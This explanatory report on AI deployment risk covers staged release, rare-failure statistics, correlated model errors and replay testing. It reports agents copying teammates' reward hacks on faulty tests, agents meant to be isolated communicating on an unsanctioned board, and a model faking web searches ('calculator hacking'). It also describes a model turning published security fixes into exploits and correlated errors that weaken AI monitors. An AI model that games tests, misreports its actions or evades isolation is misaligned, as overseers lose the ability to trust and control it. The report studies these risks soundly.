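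In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately used the gap. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software entirely on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months after the announcement, the same researchers judged that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and lacked meaningful safeguards.

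The head start was real, but organisations still have to fix a flaw after finding it. In the patching records, organisations that fully fixed a known and actively exploited flaw took a median of 43 days, well within the five-month head start. But they fully fixed only about a quarter of such flaws, and the rest would still be open when the head start ended.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users. From these fixes, the model built working attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to open a web page for the attack to read files and steal saved passwords. Once an open-weight model is released, defenders therefore have less time to deliver every later fix.

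### Hosting first and publishing later

A developer can create its own warning period by hosting a model before publishing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned a ten-day wait for the earlier Kimi K3. During the wait, the developer has logs, can change the model for everyone at once, and can still decide not to publish.

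Ten or twelve days is probably long enough to catch a fault as obvious as the flattery in GPT-4o, but it leaves little time for outside testing. In July AISI planned to evaluate Kimi K3 once the weights were public, which was too late to influence the decision to publish them. Moonshot also announced both publication dates in advance, which suggests it was not waiting for the results of any particular test.

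A longer wait would hurt a company like Moonshot a lot. Demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so a developer that is short of chips has a strong reason to publish quickly. As a compromise, the length of the wait could depend on the danger. If comparable weights are already available, the developer could publish soon. If its model would be the first open one to reach a new level in hacking or biology, the developer could wait several months, with outside testers at work from the first day.

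## Failures that first appear at large scale

A developer that hosts a model for a while before publishing its weights has more time to look for faults, but tests of ordinary size will miss some of them for three main reasons. A failure may be so rare that finding one example takes millions of conversations. It may occur only when several users or AI agents interact, while most tests examine one conversation at a time. Or it may happen because many people rely on the same model and so all make the same mistake at once. Running more of the same tests helps only with rare failures.

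### Rare failures

Suppose a fault appears in a share $p$ of conversations, and testers examine $n$ conversations picked at random from real use. The chance that they see no example is $(1-p)^n$. To find out how common the fault could be despite a clean result, they look for the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

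When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three, used earlier for tests of corrected models, gives an upper limit on a fault's rate when no test fails. At 95% confidence, the limit is about three divided by the number of tests. After 10,000 clean tests, a fault could still affect up to 0.03% of conversations. A chatbot that handles a billion conversations a day could then fail up to 300,000 times a day.

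Now take a fault that appears in one conversation per million. It has about a 1% chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, yet it occurs about 1,000 times a day at a billion conversations. Testers would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. (A billion is a round number, but a realistic one for the largest services. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, though one conversation often contains several messages.)

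Drug trials miss rare reactions for the same reason. When a study reports zero cases of an adverse effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The first question matters at least as much for chatbots, because the rule of three assumes that testers recognise a fault when they see it. Testers who check only for insults will miss flattery even if they read a million conversations.

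Developers can find rare faults sooner by testing models on difficult requests instead of random ones. But a failure on a difficult request does not show how often ordinary users will encounter the same fault.

#### Forecasting from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet happened. A model's answers vary, so the same request might produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. The researchers estimated this probability for each test request, even if the model had never actually given the bad answer. They then looked at how the probability for the riskiest requests grew as they tried more requests. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds, they found that roughly

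$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

To illustrate the forecast with invented numbers, suppose the riskiest of 100 test requests has a one-in-a-million ($10^{-6}$) chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 ($10^{-4}$) chance. Testing ten times as many requests has cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Another tenfold increase should cut it by a third again, to about 2.7, which is a chance of 0.2%. At 100,000 requests, the chance is about 1.7%. After testing 1,000 requests that each produced dangerous instructions at most once in 10,000 attempts, the developer would expect the riskiest of 100,000 to produce them about once in 60.

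Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Underestimating the risk gives false reassurance, and their method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 100 harms a day could mean ten or 1,000. Most of the misuse tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase, but going from 10,000 tests to a billion conversations is a 100,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones, but people trying to misuse a model have good reason to send different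 ones.

Newer methods deliberately make the failure more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of the model, collecting its answers and then correcting for how much more likely it was than the original to give each one. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each instance counts as one thousandth of an answer. The researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have about a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

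These estimates are less reliable for the rarest failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing methods can wrongly return zero. All of these methods require the developer to specify the failure in advance, so they cannot estimate the probability of a fault that nobody has thought of.

#### Rare users

Sometimes the user's situation is what is unusual. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of crisis or unhealthy attachment when they use ChatGPT. The last column below assumes 700 million weekly users, about the number in mid-2025.

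| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including less explicit signs) | 1,050,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,050,000 |

The groups overlap, and the figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. Such crises are rare enough that a trial could easily miss the people for whom a bad answer matters most. In a week-long trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users, about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania. If the model mishandled one such case in ten, there would be an even chance that the trial contained no mishandled cases.

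Finding these conversations afterwards is also hard. OpenAI compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If 100 messages in a million show these signs, it would find 90 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

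OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses in real use by 65% for psychosis and mania and by about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the August 2025 version. This is fairly good evidence for correcting a model after release, since a company with fewer conversations would have struggled to measure the change. But OpenAI did not publish the original rate of unsatisfactory responses, so outsiders cannot tell how many remained. The standard for an unsatisfactory response is also somewhat uncertain, because the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

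### Failures that need several agents

Agents that behave well alone can behave badly after seeing one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. Vaid registered the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report the problem if they could not complete the task as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

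Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding an AI reviewer gave only partial protection. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code in the record still cheated. This is a problem for fix-after-incident safety, because the reviewer had caught and rejected the cheat, but other agents could still copy it from the record.

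Early warnings worked much better than late ones. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat before the cheat had been labelled, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%.

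The results varied a lot between settings. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Some of the cheating in teams was also not caused by teammates. A single sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests made 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. A developer could find that problem by testing one agent with the same instructions used in deployment.

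A large network mainly makes a first cheat more likely, since copying takes only two agents. Among agents that could not yet see anybody's work and had no such sentence, Vaid found that none of 155 in teams of seven cheated, and two of 159 in teams of 256 did. If each agent has a 1% chance of cheating unprompted, a team of four has about a 4% chance of containing a cheat for others to copy, and a team of 256 has a 92% chance.

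Group size can also change which behaviour a group of agents settles on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which pairs of agents choose between two words and score points if they match. Agents based on one model, Llama, individually preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For another model and pair of words, the outcome remained partly random until the group reached about 10,000 agents. A tester who examined only one agent or a few could therefore have predicted the wrong result. The choice of word was harmless, however, and the largest groups were simulations based on recorded probabilities rather than live models.

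Testers may not always need very large groups to find these failures. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found the same general pattern at every size, though larger groups were perhaps slightly more prone to collective errors. A trial with 50 agents would therefore have revealed most of the problem.

Testers also need to know which agents can communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

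### Errors that many users share

Suppose 1,000 pharmacies check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and each has a 1% chance of missing a particular combination. If their mistakes are independent, about ten pharmacies miss it, and a patient who asks at two will almost certainly get a warning. If they all rely on the same model, either all of them miss it or none do, and in the 1% of cases where they all miss it, asking at a second pharmacy does not help. The average number of pharmacies that miss the combination is ten either way, so a test of accuracy cannot distinguish the two situations.

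Using different models offers less protection than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

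Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, got the same 5.2% of maths problems wrong. That was more than twice the rate Chen would have predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On such problems, a user who switches to another company's model still gets a wrong answer.

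Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model with one ranking, 75% would have received none, because every firm would have interviewed the same people.

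That does not establish that using one model is worse for applicants overall. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuited to the job. In a fuller simulation, where each firm hired only one person, applicants who found jobs liked them better on average when all the firms shared a model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting people out. Their objection is much less relevant to the pharmacies, where nobody benefits when they all make the same mistake.

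Shared errors also weaken monitoring, because developers often use one model to check another. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong at once 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 4.2% of the time if the correlation is 0.36. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one comparison. The rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another comparison it rose slightly. Adding more checkers also has limited benefit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine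 AI judges was equivalent to only about two independent ones.

Once somebody finds the pharmacies' mistake, a provider that hosts their shared model can fix it for all 1,000 at once. But the mistake may go unnoticed for a long time, because the pharmacies' answers all agree.

### When more users mean faster detection

Supporters of releasing early can reply that scale makes faults easier to find. A fault that affects one conversation in a million is almost invisible to a company that handles 10,000 conversations a day, but a company that handles a billion a day sees a pattern within hours.

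This is true, but it helps less than it seems to. Suppose users report a share $r$ of harms, and the provider needs $k$ reports to recognise a pattern. In the earlier notation, $N$ copies each do harm at a rate $h$ per day, so the detection delay is

$$D = \frac{k}{r\,h\,N}$$

More use makes $D$ shorter. But the number of harms before recognition is $hND = k/r$, which does not depend on $N$ at all. The total, including harms during the remedy delay $R$, is

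$$H = \frac{k}{r} + hNR$$

If users report 1% of cases of the fault that occurs 1,000 times a day, and the provider needs three reports to recognise it, about 300 harms will occur first, over seven hours. A service a tenth as large would take three days to reach the same number. If the fix then takes one day, the larger service causes another 1,000 harms and the smaller one 100. A larger service therefore detects the fault sooner, but after just as many harms, and causes more harm during each day spent on the fix.

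Better reporting reduces the number of people harmed. OpenAI uses AI judges to search past conversations for signs that users have become unhappier, and then looks for misbehaviour that might explain it. The company reports that conversations with these signs are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Automated searches can find problems that no user reports, but they are less likely to catch a model that flatters people, since flattery may make users happier.

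With enough users, a provider can also detect a small rise in a common illness. In the earlier example of a chatbot that raised psychotic illness by 10%, about two weeks of data would distinguish the rise from chance if the provider learned of every case and knew exactly how many to expect without the chatbot. But if its estimate of the expected number was 10% too high, it would see no rise, and having more users would not correct the estimate.

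Fixing a model after an incident works best for harms that users or monitors can see quickly and trace to the model, such as a wrong drug dose or an obscene picture. It works badly for harms that take years to appear. It also works badly when agents from several companies interact, because each provider may see only its own agents' actions.

Fixing failures after they occur is not enough when a single failure is catastrophic. At a billion conversations a day, a failure that happens once in ten billion conversations would occur every ten days on average. Heavy use would reveal such a failure quickly, but only after it had caused harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that once a billion people keep agents running continuously, even one-in-a-billion failures could happen many times.

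### Testing on replayed conversations

Developers can get some of the information that scale provides without exposing users to a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate search looks for new kinds.

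The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series to test whether replay could predict which of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Those tests used prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

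For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, largely because many of the rates hardly changed. It also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which they expect to be able to reduce.

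Replay would have found the same fault before it first reached users. The fault appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it when they later simulated that release. This is the clearest example of replay finding a failure that nobody had thought to test for, though it is only one example and the fault was fairly common.

Models also seem less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of traditional test conversations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

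Testing a new model by replaying past conversations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million; the chance is about 10%. Because the new model writes only one reply per conversation, replay also misses harms that build up over weeks as a user and a model respond to each other. Records of how people used last year's model may also contain few examples of what they will try with a more capable one.

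Outsiders can use the method too, with less accuracy. When the researchers replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. This could be especially useful for open-weight models, whose developers have to find a fault before publication if they want to correct every copy.

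### Releasing in stages

After testing a new hosted model, a provider can release it to a small share of users first. Nobody seems to have published good measurements of how often this catches faults in AI models, but the formula above shows what it can achieve. The table uses the same fault, which occurs 1,000 times a day at full release, and assumes the provider needs three cases to recognise it and one day to fix it.

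| Release | Share of cases reported or detected | Time to recognise | Harms before recognition | Harms during the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1% | 7 hours | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 1% of users first | 1% | 30 days | 300 | 10 | 310 |
| Everyone at once | 50% | 9 minutes | 6 | 1,000 | 1,006 |
| 1% of users first | 50% | 14 hours | 6 | 10 | 16 |

A staged release mostly prevents harm that would have happened while the provider was working on the fix. It needs good monitoring to be practical. If the provider relies on user reports and users report 1% of cases, the first stage has to last about a month. Even a long first stage fails if the provider measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it counted thumbs-up ratings in its trial of the flattering GPT-4o.

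Small release stages are particularly bad at revealing failures that involve several agents. If 1% of agents run the new version and agents meet at random, both will be running it in only one of every 10,000 meetings. A fault that requires two copies would then be 10,000 times rarer than after full release, although the number of agents running the new version is only 100 times smaller. A provider can reduce this problem by giving the new version to every agent in a few organisations, so that the copies work together as they would later. Those organisations would take on more of the risk, so the provider should ask them first and be able to restore the old version quickly.
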